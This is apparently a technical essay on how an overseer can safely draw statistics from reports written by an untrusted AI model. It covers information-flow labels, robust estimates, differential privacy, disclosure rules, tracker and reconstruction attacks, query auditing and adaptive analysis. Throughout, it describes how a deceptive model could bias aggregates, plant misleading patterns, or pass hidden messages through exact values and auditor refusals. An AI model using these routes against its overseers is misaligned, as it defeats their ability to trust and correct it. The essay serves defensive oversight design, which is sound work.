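A value of the right type can still do harm if it influences a decision it shouldn't. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FIDES, a system that attaches labels to data. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may see it. Anything computed from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted, including whatever a model writes after reading it. Before the agent takes an action with consequences, the software checks the labels against a fixed policy.

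With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. Attacks got through without the policy checks, so the labels alone don't stop them. With the checks on, FIDES also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. It did better because it hides untrusted data in variables, which keeps the data from tainting everything the agent does afterwards.

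FIDES also records the type of each value and ranks types by how much information they can carry. A true-or-false value ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. A policy can refuse to let untrusted free text influence an action but allow an untrusted true-or-false value, because it carries at most one bit. Even one bit can cause harm, depending on what it decides.

In the running example, these rules would label the overseer's percentage as untrusted, no matter how many reports went into it. The label would also record that the percentage can take only 101 values. The overseer could reasonably use such a figure to decide which software to inspect first, but not whether to skip inspection.

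Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) object in *Secure-CUA* that Untrusted Content Masking returns its answers to the main model without controlling how they influence what the model does next. They propose bounded endorsement, in which the system fixes what information it will take from untrusted content, and how it may use that information, before it reads any of the content. At each step, the agent writes a short program that contains its questions, the permitted types of answer and the action to take in each case. An isolated model then answers the questions. The answers can determine which branch of the program runs, but can't add a new one.

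Choudhary and colleagues prove that untrusted content can influence the agent only in these permitted ways, if the system labels all of it correctly and its own software is sound. To measure usefulness, they tested Secure-CUA without attacks on 400 web tasks, with three models and five runs of each. It completed 53.55% of the tasks, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA, a design that commits to one program for the whole task. Secure-CUA writes a new program at each step, so it can adapt to what is on the screen, but it takes about three times as long as the undefended agent.

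An overseer can follow the same principle without special software by writing down the question, the statistic and the decision rule before the extractor reads anything. For example, the rule might be to delay a release if more than 5% of the reports describe a serious flaw. Committing in advance removes much of the temptation to open the worst reports or to keep asking questions until the answer looks right. But it relies on the overseer to keep to the rule, whereas Secure-CUA enforces its programs in software. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that bounded endorsement does not make the answers correct. If the untrusted model makes a true 20% look like 3%, an overseer who follows the rule will approve the release.

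## How far can hostile records move a statistic?

To make a true 20% look like 3%, an adversary has to turn 1,700 of the 10,000 answers from yes to no. Another statistic might take more or fewer changed records, and statisticians have studied since the 1960s how much bad data each kind can tolerate. Computer scientists later found that adding random noise to the result also limits the effect of any one record. Choosing a tolerant statistic and adding noise both work against a few hostile records, but neither protects an overseer whose whole corpus comes from one hostile model, unless the overseer accepts learning little from it.

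### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data are wrong. Its standard model of bad data goes back to a 1964 paper by Peter Huber, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024). A share η of the data follows an unwanted distribution H, and the rest follows the distribution P that the statistician wants to learn about, so the data as a whole follow (1 − η)P + ηH. In the overseer's case, the adversary can choose any H. Fake customer reviews fit this model well. *Differential Aggregation against General Colluding Attackers* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) cites a newspaper report about businesses that hired online workers to post five-star reviews.

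The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of corrupted records that can push it to infinity. One record is enough to do this to the mean if values have no upper limit, as with the trillion-dollar damage estimate that raised an average by $100 million. Moving the median that far takes half the records. The trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest few per cent of values before averaging, falls in between. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives it a breakdown point of 501 records in 10,000 if the program discards 500 values at each end.

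Half is also the best possible result for any estimate that rises by one when every value rises by one. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out that without this condition, a constant would do best by this measure. An overseer who always writes down "4" would be unaffected by hostile records but would learn nothing from the honest ones.

Suppose the extractor gives each of 10,000 reports a severity score from 0 to 10, and the honest mean is 4. If an adversary replaces a random 5% of the reports with ones that score 10, the mean rises to 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.3. The median moves to the 52.6th percentile of the honest scores, because the 500 hostile scores fill the top places in the ranking and the middle of the list now falls at the 5,000th of the 9,500 honest scores.

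How far that is in points depends on the honest scores. If they run evenly from 0 to 8, the results are as follows.

| Hostile reports, all scoring 10 | Mean | Trimmed mean (5% off each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5% | 4.30 | 4.21 | 4.21 |
| 20% | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.00 |
| 40% | 6.40 | 6.54 | 6.67 |
| 60% | 7.60 | 7.86 | 10.00 |

At low hostile shares, the median is only slightly better than the mean, and at 40% it is worse. The breakdown point doesn't predict this because it concerns estimates that grow without limit, which the mean or median of scores from 0 to 10 can't do. A more useful measure here is the smallest hostile share that moves the estimate by a chosen distance, which *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) calls the δ-breakdown point. To move the estimate from 4 to 5, 16.7% of the reports must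 be hostile for the mean and 20% for the median.

The median can even move more than the mean. Suppose 5,100 of 10,000 honest reports score 1 and the other 4,900 score 7. Replacing 200 of the 1s with hostile 7s moves the median from 1 to 7, but the mean only from 3.94 to 4.06. Limiting the extractor to a narrow range of values therefore already gives an overseer much of the protection that robust statistics offers. The median is most valuable for quantities with no natural ceiling, such as costs.

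The median doesn't help with the overseer's main question, because the median of 10,000 yes-or-no answers is the majority answer and the overseer wants the share of yes answers. That share is a mean of zeros and ones, and no calculation can remove the effect of hostile answers from it. Suppose 24% of the answers are yes and the overseer knows that at most 5% of the reports are hostile. If the full 5% are hostile, the share of yes answers among the honest reports is 20% if every hostile answer is yes, and 25.3% if every hostile answer is no. The overseer sees the same answers in both cases, so nothing computed from them can show which is true. The overseer can still report the range. With an observed share p and a hostile share of at most η, the honest share lies between (p − η)/(1 − η) and p/(1 − η), as long as p is at least η.

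More data would not narrow this range. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), the error of the median under contamination is the sum of two terms, as it is for many robust estimates. The first comes from random sampling and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The second comes from the hostile records and does not shrink with more data if their share stays the same. With 10,000 reports, 1/√n is 1%, so a 5% hostile share matters more than chance, and a million reports with the same share would barely reduce the total error.

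### Limiting the influence of one record

Differential privacy starts from a different concern, which is how much a published figure reveals about one person in the data. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper that introduced the idea, define it as a property of the program that computes the figure. A program M is ε-differentially private if, for every two corpora x and x′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

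Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The condition is that changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. For small ε this factor is close to 1 + ε, and at ε = 0.1 it is 1.105. An exact count can't meet this condition. If one corpus contains 2,000 flawed programs and its neighbour 2,001, the output "2,001" is impossible for the first and certain for the second. The output must therefore be random unless it ignores the data.

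The amount of randomness needed depends on the statistic's sensitivity, the most it can change when one record changes. A count has a sensitivity of 1, and the mean of 10,000 scores from 0 to 10 has a sensitivity of 0.001. The Laplace mechanism adds noise y with probability density (1/2λ)·e^(−|y|/λ), where λ is the sensitivity divided by ε. For a count at ε = 0.1, λ is 10.

Changing one record moves the true count by at most 1, so the distance from the true count to any given output also changes by at most 1. The density at that output therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(1/10), as the definition requires.

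The noise adds very little error to the overseer's statistic. The noise has a standard deviation of λ√2, or about 14 reports out of 10,000, and 99% of the time it is smaller than 47 reports, less than half a percentage point.

Differential privacy also limits how much one record can influence an overseer who reads the result. Dwork and colleagues prove that anything computed from a differentially private result has the same guarantee. This includes the overseer's decision, provided the overseer sees nothing else from the corpus. If the overseer would approve a release with probability 10%, rewriting one report in any way can raise that to at most 11.05%. Dwork and colleagues also describe a game-theoretic version by Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar, in which someone who contributes one record can change their own expected benefit by at most the same factor, so they have little reason to lie.

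In an exact count of 10,000 reports, each report can move the result by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but that can be enough near a threshold. Suppose a release is delayed if more than 5% of the reports describe a serious flaw. With 500 such reports the release goes ahead, and with 501 it doesn't, so one hostile report could decide the outcome. If Laplace noise with ε = 0.1 is added to the count, the probability of a delay is 50% in the first case and 54.8% in the second. The overseer has to accept that the noise makes close decisions partly random. Running the program again to average out the noise would weaken the protection, because the ε of each run adds to the total. Ten runs at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 1.

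### When records collude

The limit on an adversary's influence grows exponentially with the number of records they control. Changing one record multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, so changing k records one at a time multiplies it by at most e^(kε). Dwork and colleagues call this result group privacy. At ε = 0.1, ten records can change a probability by a factor of up to 2.72. For 100 records the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to be a useful limit. If an overseer would otherwise approve a dangerous release 1% of the time, 47 hostile records raise the limit on that probability above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

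Noise also doesn't correct bias. If an adversary changes 500 answers from no to yes, a true 20% becomes 25%. The noise averages zero, so the expected result stays at 25%, and individual results vary around it by about 0.14 percentage points. Such a figure wouldn't look suspicious. To hide a group of 500 records as thoroughly as ε = 0.1 hides one, the program would need 500 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 7,100 reports in a count that can't exceed 10,000.

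In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) studied this problem for machine learning, where an adversary plants or alters training examples to control what a model learns, an attack called data poisoning. They score an attack by how far it falls short of its goal, such as the distance between the trained model and the one the adversary wants. If the training method is ε-differentially private, changing k examples can't reduce the expected score below e^(−kε) times its original value. Reducing it by a factor of τ therefore takes at least (1/ε)·ln τ examples, so for τ = 100 and ε = 0.1 the adversary again needs at least 47.

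Many practical systems use a relaxed definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which lets each probability exceed the usual limit by a small amount δ. Ma and colleagues show that it protects less, because a finite number of changed examples might bring the cost to zero, which no number can do under the strict definition.

They then attacked private training methods to see how much of this protection held in practice. On 317 artificial data points, changing ten had little effect, but the attacks improved steadily as the number rose to 100. Another test used 1,598 wines with quality ratings and a model trained with ε = 1. They tried to make the model rate one of the worst wines highly, and altering 100 records (6.3%) brought the prediction much closer to that goal.

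The attacks still did much less damage than the theorem allows. With 100 changed records and ε = 1, the formula allows the cost to fall by a factor of e^100, which is too large to be a useful limit. Ma and colleagues suggest that the formula may overstate the possible damage because it ignores how a particular method learns, or that their attacks may have been too weak. The second explanation is more worrying for an overseer, because a more capable adversary might do damage closer to the theorem's limit.

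Researchers disagree about how useful differential privacy is as a defence. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes work by Hong and colleagues, who found that a common private training method resists poisoning. The method caps each example's effect on the model and then adds noise, and poisoned examples tend to have unusually large effects. The cap works like limiting a severity score to 10. But *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) calls the bound by Ma and colleagues loose, and reports a claim by Jagielski and Oprea that differential privacy can't by itself serve as a defence against poisoning. The mathematics supports using it as a defence only when the adversary controls at most a few dozen records and ε is small.

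### Why the noise should come last

So far, a trusted program has counted the true answers and added noise once, to the total. In local differential privacy, each participant adds noise to their own answer before sending it, so nobody has to trust whoever does the counting. Google and Apple have used this method to collect data from people's devices. An overseer might consider it if the reports belonged to several companies that wanted to keep their contents secret, but it gives hostile participants far more power over the result.

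Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, explain why using randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s for asking embarrassing questions. Suppose each participant sends their true answer with probability 55% and the opposite with probability 45%, which gives an ε of about 0.2. About 45% of the messages will be yes if nobody's true answer is yes, and about 55% if everybody's is. The true share of yes answers can therefore range from 0% to 100% while the expected share of yes messages varies by only ten percentage points. To estimate the true share, the program subtracts 45 points from the observed share and multiplies the result by ten.

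That multiplication applies to hostile messages too. If an adversary flips 100 of 10,000 messages from no to yes, the observed share of yes messages rises by one percentage point and the estimate rises by ten. In a plain count, the same 100 changes would add one point. Flipping 1,000 messages could make a true 0% look like 100%.

Local noise also gives a less accurate estimate when everyone is honest. In this example, the estimate has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, compared with 0.07 points when a trusted program adds Laplace noise with the same ε to the total.

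Cheu and colleagues prove that the weakness is not peculiar to randomised response. Their result covers every local method in which participants send their messages without a back-and-forth exchange. If m of the n participants are hostile, then up to constant factors:

- Participants who follow the method but lie about their data can shift a result by m/n, as in any survey.
- Participants who choose their messages freely can shift the mean of yes-or-no answers by m/(εn).
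- When each participant reports one of d categories, hostile ones can shift the estimated frequencies by about m√d/(εn).

The proof shows that two situations can produce nearly the same messages. In one, the true answers are half yes and half no, and the hostile participants all send yes. In the other, everyone is honest and more of the true answers are yes. No way of processing the messages can therefore reliably separate the two cases, and Cheu and colleagues conclude that robust statistics can't correct the estimate.

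The number of categories matters a great deal. If an overseer asked which of 100 types of flaw each report describes, with local noise at ε = 0.1, the third formula suggests that roughly 1% of the participants could make the results meaningless. The choice of method also matters. In a simple version of randomised response, each participant sends one noisy bit per category, which lets hostile participants do about √d times more damage than the most resistant methods allow. Those methods compress each participant's message to a single bit.

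Later researchers have tried to detect or undo such attacks. According to Du and colleagues, discarding extreme values works poorly because strong noise makes honest values look extreme too, and removing them biases the mean. Their method estimates what share of the participants are hostile, which way they are pushing and what values they send, then subtracts their combined effect without trying to identify individual attackers. It puts participants in groups with different amounts of noise, so that attackers can't behave well while they are being measured and cheat afterwards. The method assumes that fewer than half of the participants are hostile.

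Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, look for statistical patterns in the messages to find fake participants. Against a well-known attack, their method had an F1 score of about 0.8 in most cases, compared with 0.3 for earlier work. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a detector misses fakes and when it flags honest participants.) They also devised an attack that defeats this kind of search by varying the fake messages the way real noise would. A second test, which detects only whether an attack is under way, was 100% accurate in almost all the settings they tried. The most helpful step for repairing the estimates was to require that no frequency be negative and that all of them add up to one.

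These defences catch participants who tamper with the noise. Li and colleagues note that unless the defender already knows the truth, they cannot tell an honest participant from one who follows the method faithfully but starts from false data. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) extends the attacks to rankings, and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) extends them to counts of three-way connections in networks.

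Cheu and colleagues recommend either checking that participants add their noise correctly or using cryptography to imitate a trusted central program. The overseer in the example has an easier solution, because a trusted program already counts the extractors' answers and can add the noise to the total. The overseer must avoid asking each extractor to randomise its own answer. Even with a separate context for each report, an extractor that a report has taken over could skip the randomising, and its answer would then count several times.

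### When one model wrote everything

Every guarantee above depends on the number of hostile records. A model that wrote all 10,000 reports can change all of them, so limiting the influence of one report barely limits the influence of the model. To limit the model's influence, the overseer has to treat the whole corpus as a single record. The inequality in the definition must then hold for any two corpora the model could have written.

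This also limits what the overseer can learn, as a short calculation shows. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the program outputs the figure y when the corpus is x. The guarantee says that P(y | x) ≤ e^ε · P(y | x′) for every other corpus x′. The overseer doesn't know which corpus the model wrote, so from the overseer's point of view the overall probability of y, P(y), is an average of P(y | x′) over all the possibilities. Averaging the right-hand side gives

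P(y | x) ≤ e^ε · P(y).

The information the figure carries about the corpus is the average of log₂[P(y | x)/P(y)]. The inequality caps every term at log₂(e^ε), or about 1.44ε bits. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves a more general bound. At ε = 0.1 the cap is 0.144 bits, about a seventh of what a yes-or-no answer can carry. An ordinary percentage rounded to a whole number can carry up to 6.7 bits.

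The count can now change by 10,000 when the "record" changes, so at ε = 0.1 the Laplace mechanism must add noise with a standard deviation of about 141,000 reports. With that much noise, a count of 90,000 flawed programs would not be unusual, even though there are only 10,000 programs.

Even a single yes-or-no question becomes nearly unanswerable. Suppose the model is honest, and the overseer asks whether most of the software is sound, considering both answers equally likely beforehand. To be right with probability a in both cases, the program must output "sound" with probability a when most of the software is sound and 1 − a when it isn't. The guarantee allows these two probabilities to differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so a can't exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε). *Differential Privacy* (2011) derives a general bound on leaked information that gives the same limit in this case, and proves that there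 is always a program that reaches the bound.

| ε for the whole corpus | Largest factor by which the model can change any probability | Most information about the corpus, in bits | Best accuracy on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.144 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.44 | 73.1% |
| 2.94 | 19 | 4.25 | 95% |
| 4.60 | 99 | 6.63 | 99% |

At ε = 0.1, the program does little better than a coin toss. To be right 95% of the time about an honest model, the overseer needs an ε of at least 2.94. But at that ε, a dishonest model can raise the probability of a false "sound" verdict from 5% to 95% by writing the corpus it would have written if the software were sound. When a figure depends only on the model's text, lowering ε reduces both the model's influence on the overseer and what the overseer can learn, because the inequality applies equally to true and false reports.

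With many independent authors, a program can tightly limit each author's influence and still let the overseer learn a lot from the whole corpus. If 10,000 people each wrote one report and the program protects each report with ε = 0.1, no author can change the probability of any output by more than a factor of 1.105. The limit on what the overseer can learn from the corpus is 1,443 bits, which is 10,000 times the limit for one report. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the field's aim as learning useful things about a population while learning nothing about an individual. If one model wrote every report, the population is a single individual, so limiting that model's influence limits what the overseer can learn by the same amount. Several models with correlated errors would fall somewhere between these two cases.

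The limit of 1,443 bits holds only for the strict definition of differential privacy. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (De, 2011) shows that a program can satisfy the relaxed version for each record, with an extremely small δ, and still reveal almost the entire database. An overseer who uses differential privacy to limit how much information gets through therefore needs the strict version.

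The inequality limits only what comes from the corpus, so an overseer can add evidence that the model didn't write, such as independent tests of a sample of the software, to gain accuracy without giving the model more power. Without such evidence, the overseer's remaining safeguard is to restrict which decisions are based on the figure.

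## What do disclosure rules and query auditing add?

An overseer rarely asks for only one percentage. After learning that 20% of the software has a serious flaw, they will want to know whether the share is higher for older software or for software written in Java. Each answer may be harmless by itself, but a reader can combine several to work out what a single record contains. Statistical offices have long faced this problem. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that every statistic contains small traces of the data behind it, so somebody who compares enough statistics can infer facts about one person.

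Statistical offices developed disclosure rules to keep each record's true value hidden. The overseer doesn't mind learning that a particular program has a flaw, but wants to avoid receiving values that an untrusted model was free to choose. Some of the rules serve both aims, while others would only withhold information from the overseer.

### Rules for a single table

Under a minimum cell size of 10, an office publishes no figure for a group of nine or fewer. This rule also works well for AI output. One report can move a percentage by ten points in a group of 10, but by only one point in a group of 100. The rule also stops the overseer from dividing a table so finely that it turns back into a list of records. With a minimum of 100, the 10,000 reports can fill at most 100 cells.

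For totals, such as company revenues, statistical offices also check whether one or two contributors account for most of a table cell, because a competitor could then estimate those contributors' figures. The same check would catch a report that puts the damage from one flaw at a trillion dollars. An office would withhold the total, but the overseer can cap the values or use the median instead.

Other rules protect only privacy. If all 50 answers in a cell are yes, publishing "100%" reveals every one of them, so an office may withhold the figure. The overseer has no reason to withhold it, because it is useful to know that every program in a group is flawed.

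Suppression means leaving a cell blank. One blank is often not enough. If a row total is 500 and the other cells add up to 493, a reader can work out that the missing number is 7, so offices blank out further cells. For the overseer, the blanks are themselves a problem if the model can control where they fall. If the extractor sorts the reports by type of flaw, for example, what the model writes in them determines which types fall below the minimum, and so which cells are blank. The overseer can prevent this by using categories from a source that the model doesn't control, such as their own list of the programs and the languages those programs use. The size of each cell then doesn't depend on what the model writes.

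Rounding leaves fewer possible values for each figure, which limits what the model can convey through it. Rounding is a weaker defence against a reader who combines figures. Suppose a program rounds counts to the nearest 5, and a reader asks for the number of yes answers in a group both with and without one report. If that report says yes, there is a one-in-five chance that the two counts round to different multiples of 5, which proves that the report says yes. A reader who repeats this with ten different groups has about an 89% chance of getting that proof at least once.

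### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose each report estimates the cost of repairs, and the overseer asks for the total over 100 reports and then over 99 of them. If the totals are $4,181,530 and $4,118,765, the remaining report's estimate must be $62,765. Both groups are far larger than a minimum cell size of 10, yet the overseer again has a single value that the AI chose. If the program doesn't limit the number of digits, the AI could even encode a message in that value.

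This is called differencing, and it can happen by accident. When a dashboard updates its total after every report, anyone who sees the total before and after an update can work out what the new report contained.

When each answer is yes or no, differencing reveals only a single yes or no. In a medical database, that could be the whole secret, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. For the overseer, it is a minor leak, so limiting the extractor to a few possible values removes most of the danger before any disclosure rule applies.

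One response to differencing is to limit how many records any two questions may share, which requires storing past questions. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) argues that access controls are the wrong tool for protecting such databases, partly because they don't account for what information a user has already received.

Limiting the overlap between questions increases the number needed to isolate one report. Suppose a questioner has the total for 100 reports and wants to isolate one by adding and subtracting other totals. The other questions must cover the remaining 99 reports, so if each can share at most 10 reports with the original group, the questioner needs at least ten more questions. But the limit also rules out ordinary analysis. The overseer couldn't ask about all the software and then about the Java programs, because the second group lies entirely inside the first.

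### The tracker

Another response is to refuse questions about groups that are too small or too large. The upper limit is necessary because a questioner could otherwise subtract the answer for everyone except one person from the total. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that these limits almost never work.

In their example, a database of 12 university employees answers questions only about groups of 2 to 10 people. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database rejects a direct question about her salary. The questioner instead asks for the total salary of all the women ($90,000) and of the women who are not computer science professors ($75,000). The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

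That method needs a new pair of groups for each person. A "general tracker" is a single group that works for every record in the database. If the database requires at least k records in a group and at least k outside it, any group T with between 2k and n − 2k of the n records is a general tracker. The total q(A) for a forbidden small group A is then

q(A) = q(A or T) + q(A or not T) − q(everyone).

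This works because the records in A appear in both of the first two groups, while every other record appears in exactly one. If the database refuses to give the total for everyone, the questioner can get it by adding q(T) and q(not T). With the men as the tracker, Dodd's salary is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

For 10,000 reports and a minimum group size of 100, any group of 200 to 9,800 reports can serve as a tracker, such as the reports on Java programs. According to Denning and colleagues, the computer scientist Jan Schlörer found that often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so a questioner can find one by guessing. Stricter size limits help little. A pair of groups can replace a single tracker until the minimum group size exceeds a third of the database, and a limit that strict would make the database useless for statistics and still not secure its records.

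The questioner in these attacks is trying to learn the contents of an individual record, which the overseer wants to avoid. An overseer who knows about trackers can choose not to use them. The risk is greater if the overseer gets curious about one report or lets an assistant choose the questions.

Denning and colleagues mention dividing the database into fixed blocks and answering questions only about whole blocks, a remedy that suits the overseer well. If every block contains at least 100 reports, no arithmetic on the answers can isolate fewer than 100. The overseer has to choose the blocks in advance, for example by programming language and age, and can't later ask about a group that includes only part of a block.

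### Rebuilding the whole list

Adding noise to the answers makes a single subtraction unreliable, but a questioner can overcome the noise by asking many questions. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003, and *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains their two main results. In their setting, the questioner knows identifying details about each of n records and wants to learn one secret bit per record. The questioner asks how many records in a given group have a secret bit of 1, and the database answers approximately. In the overseer's case, the known detail is which program a report covers, and the secret bit is the extractor's yes or no.

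In the first result, every answer can be wrong by up to αn, where α is a fraction such as 5%. The questioner asks about every possible group, then picks any list of bits that fits all the answers to within that error. This list is wrong on at most 4αn records, so when α is 5%, the questioner recovers at least 80% of the bits.

To see why, suppose a candidate list is wrong about more than 4αn records. At least half of its errors go in the same direction, so there is a group of more than 2αn records where, say, the list has 0 and the truth is 1. The questioner has asked about exactly this group. The candidate's count for it differs from the true count by more than 2αn. The published answer is within αn of the true count, so it is more than αn away from the candidate's count, and the questioner would have rejected the candidate.

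This attack takes 2^n questions. For 10,000 reports, that number has more than 3,000 digits, so nobody could carry out the attack. The second result is more practical. The questioner picks groups at random, asks a number of questions proportional only to n, and finds the list quickly with a standard optimisation method. The number of wrong bits is then at most proportional to α²n². This is a small part of the list only if the error in the answers is well below √n, which for 10,000 reports is 100 reports, or one percentage point.

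The noise that protects a single count at ε = 0.1 is too small to prevent this, since four out of five answers would be within about 16 reports of the truth. Cohen and colleagues note that the efficient attack still works if at least three-quarters of the answers have small errors. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail, because 10,000 such answers would have a combined ε of 1,000.

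Reconstruction also works in practice. Some of the same researchers successfully attacked Diffix, a commercial system built to resist such attacks with less noise than the theory calls for. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census because of a reconstruction it demonstrated in 2018. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022) automates the discovery of attacks on systems that answer only aggregate questions, so the absence of a known attack is weak evidence that such a system is secure.

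A successful reconstruction would reveal all 10,000 yes-or-no answers to the overseer, enough to contain a paragraph written by the model. No person would accidentally ask thousands of questions about random groups and solve for the list of answers. A trusted AI system exploring the corpus for the overseer might ask that many questions, though it would still have to combine the results in the right way. A firm cap on the number of questions is a simple precaution.

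### When a refusal gives something away

Query auditing replaces fixed limits with a check on each question. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* describes two forms. An offline auditor examines past questions and answers to check whether they revealed anything forbidden. An online auditor considers all the earlier questions before deciding whether to answer a new one.

For totals, an online auditor can treat every answer as an equation. The total over 100 reports is an equation with 100 unknowns, and the total over 99 of them is another. Before answering, the auditor checks whether the new equation, combined with the old ones, would let anyone solve for a single report, and refuses if it would. This blocks simple differencing and trackers, while allowing many questions that an overlap limit would rule out.

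But if the auditor looks at the data when deciding whether to answer, its refusal can reveal what it was supposed to hide. Suppose three reports each give a severity score from 0 to 10, and the auditor refuses any answer that would pin down a single score. The overseer asks for the total, which is 15, and then for the highest score, which the auditor refuses to give. If the highest score were 6 or more, several combinations would be possible and the auditor would have answered. It can't be below 5, because three such scores can't add up to 15. The refusal therefore proves that all three scores are 5.

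This is a breach of privacy for a statistical office, and it gives the model one more way to get information through to the overseer. A model that knows the auditor's rules could write its reports so that the auditor answers some questions and refuses others. Twenty questions allow about a million patterns of answers and refusals.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a solution. A simulatable auditor decides whether to refuse a new question without looking at its true answer, using only the question itself and the past questions and answers. It checks every answer that would be consistent with what the questioner already knows, and refuses if any of them would give away a record.

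In the example, a highest score of 5 is consistent with a total of 15, so the auditor refuses the question even if the highest score is actually 9. The overseer could have predicted this refusal without seeing the reports, so it gives them no information beyond the answers they already have. The drawback is that the auditor also refuses many questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

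An overseer can often make an auditor simulatable without any extra caution. If the auditor treats each total as an equation whose unknowns can be any number, whether anyone can solve for a single report depends only on which reports each question covers. This auditor misses cases where the total reveals every report, such as 100 yes answers in a group of 100 reports, but those cases matter mainly for privacy.

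### When each answer shapes the next question

Even if no answer reveals a record, a series of questions can lead to a false conclusion. Statisticians call an analysis adaptive when the choice of questions depends on earlier answers from the same data. The usual margins of error are calculated as if the analyst had chosen every question beforehand.

Suppose 20% of programs of every kind have serious flaws. The overseer has a list of 1,000 irrelevant traits, such as whether a program's name has an even number of letters, and each trait applies to about half of the programs. For each trait, the overseer asks whether it is more common among flawed programs or sound ones. By chance, nearly every trait will be slightly more common in one group. The overseer then gives each program a point for every trait on which it resembles the flawed programs, and asks what percentage of programs are flawed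 in the half with the most points. It will be about 28%, compared with 12% in the other half. If new programs were scored and divided in the same way, about 20% of each half would be flawed.

This is a version of Freedman's paradox, named after a 1983 simulation. Selecting promising variables and then testing them on the same data produced convincing relationships that didn't exist. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points to the same effect in Kaggle competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a fixed test set. When Kaggle scores the final entries on new data, the results often show that contestants had fitted their models to the quirks of the test set.

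The 28% figure is correct for the 10,000 reports, so an overseer can use it to describe them. The error comes from drawing a wider conclusion, for example that programs with high scores need more inspection in future.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* describes Thresholdout, a method that lets an analyst ask adaptive questions safely. The analyst splits the data into a training set, which the analyst can study freely, and a holdout set, which only a program can access. For each question, the program compares the averages on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point plus some noise, the program returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the finding held up. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget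 runs out.

Only findings that fail count against the analyst's limit. The number of questions the program can answer correctly grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of failures grows no faster than the square of that size. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved the underlying theorem, which shows that differentially private answers keep later findings close to the truth. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar method that can test a wider range of hypotheses.

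The overseer can instead fix all the questions in advance, which makes very efficient use of the records. With 10,000 independent records, a standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that a single percentage is within 1.4 points of the truth. At the same confidence level, the answers to 1,000 questions fixed in advance will all be within 2.3 points, and the answers to a million will all be within 3.0 points. For a given margin, the number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions.

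Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show that when adaptive questions get exact answers, the number of records needed can grow in proportion to the number of questions. Adding independent noise to each answer reduces this growth to roughly the square root of the number of questions. The cautious textbook method uses fresh records for every question. If the overseer splits the corpus into 100 parts to ask 100 adaptive questions, the margin is about 20 points, compared with 2 points for 100 questions fixed in advance.

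Fixing the questions also helps more against a hostile author than Thresholdout does. Thresholdout's guarantee assumes that the records are independent samples from one population, so that a chance pattern in the training set will probably be missing from the holdout set. But if one model wrote all the reports, it can plant a pattern throughout them. For example, it could make flaws look unusually common in Java programs, expecting the overseer to ask why, and make nearly all of those flaws seem to come from one harmless cause. A random split would put this pattern in both sets, so Thresholdout would confirm it.

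*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* also proves a bound that doesn't need independent records. If the earlier answers take up k bits, they can raise the chance of a false finding by a factor of at most 2^k. For example, if a test chosen in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of a false finding, the chance is at most 101 in a million when the overseer chooses the test after seeing one percentage rounded to a whole number, which has 101 possible values. After three such percentages, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound also multiplies the chance of a false finding on a test chosen in advance, and a deceptive model can make that chance high.

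If the overseer writes the full list of questions before seeing any answers, the model can't steer them from one question to the next. Keeping the list secret until the model has finished writing also makes it harder for the model to plant false answers to those questions. The overseer can check the list for differencing in advance, and so can decide which questions to refuse without looking at the reports.

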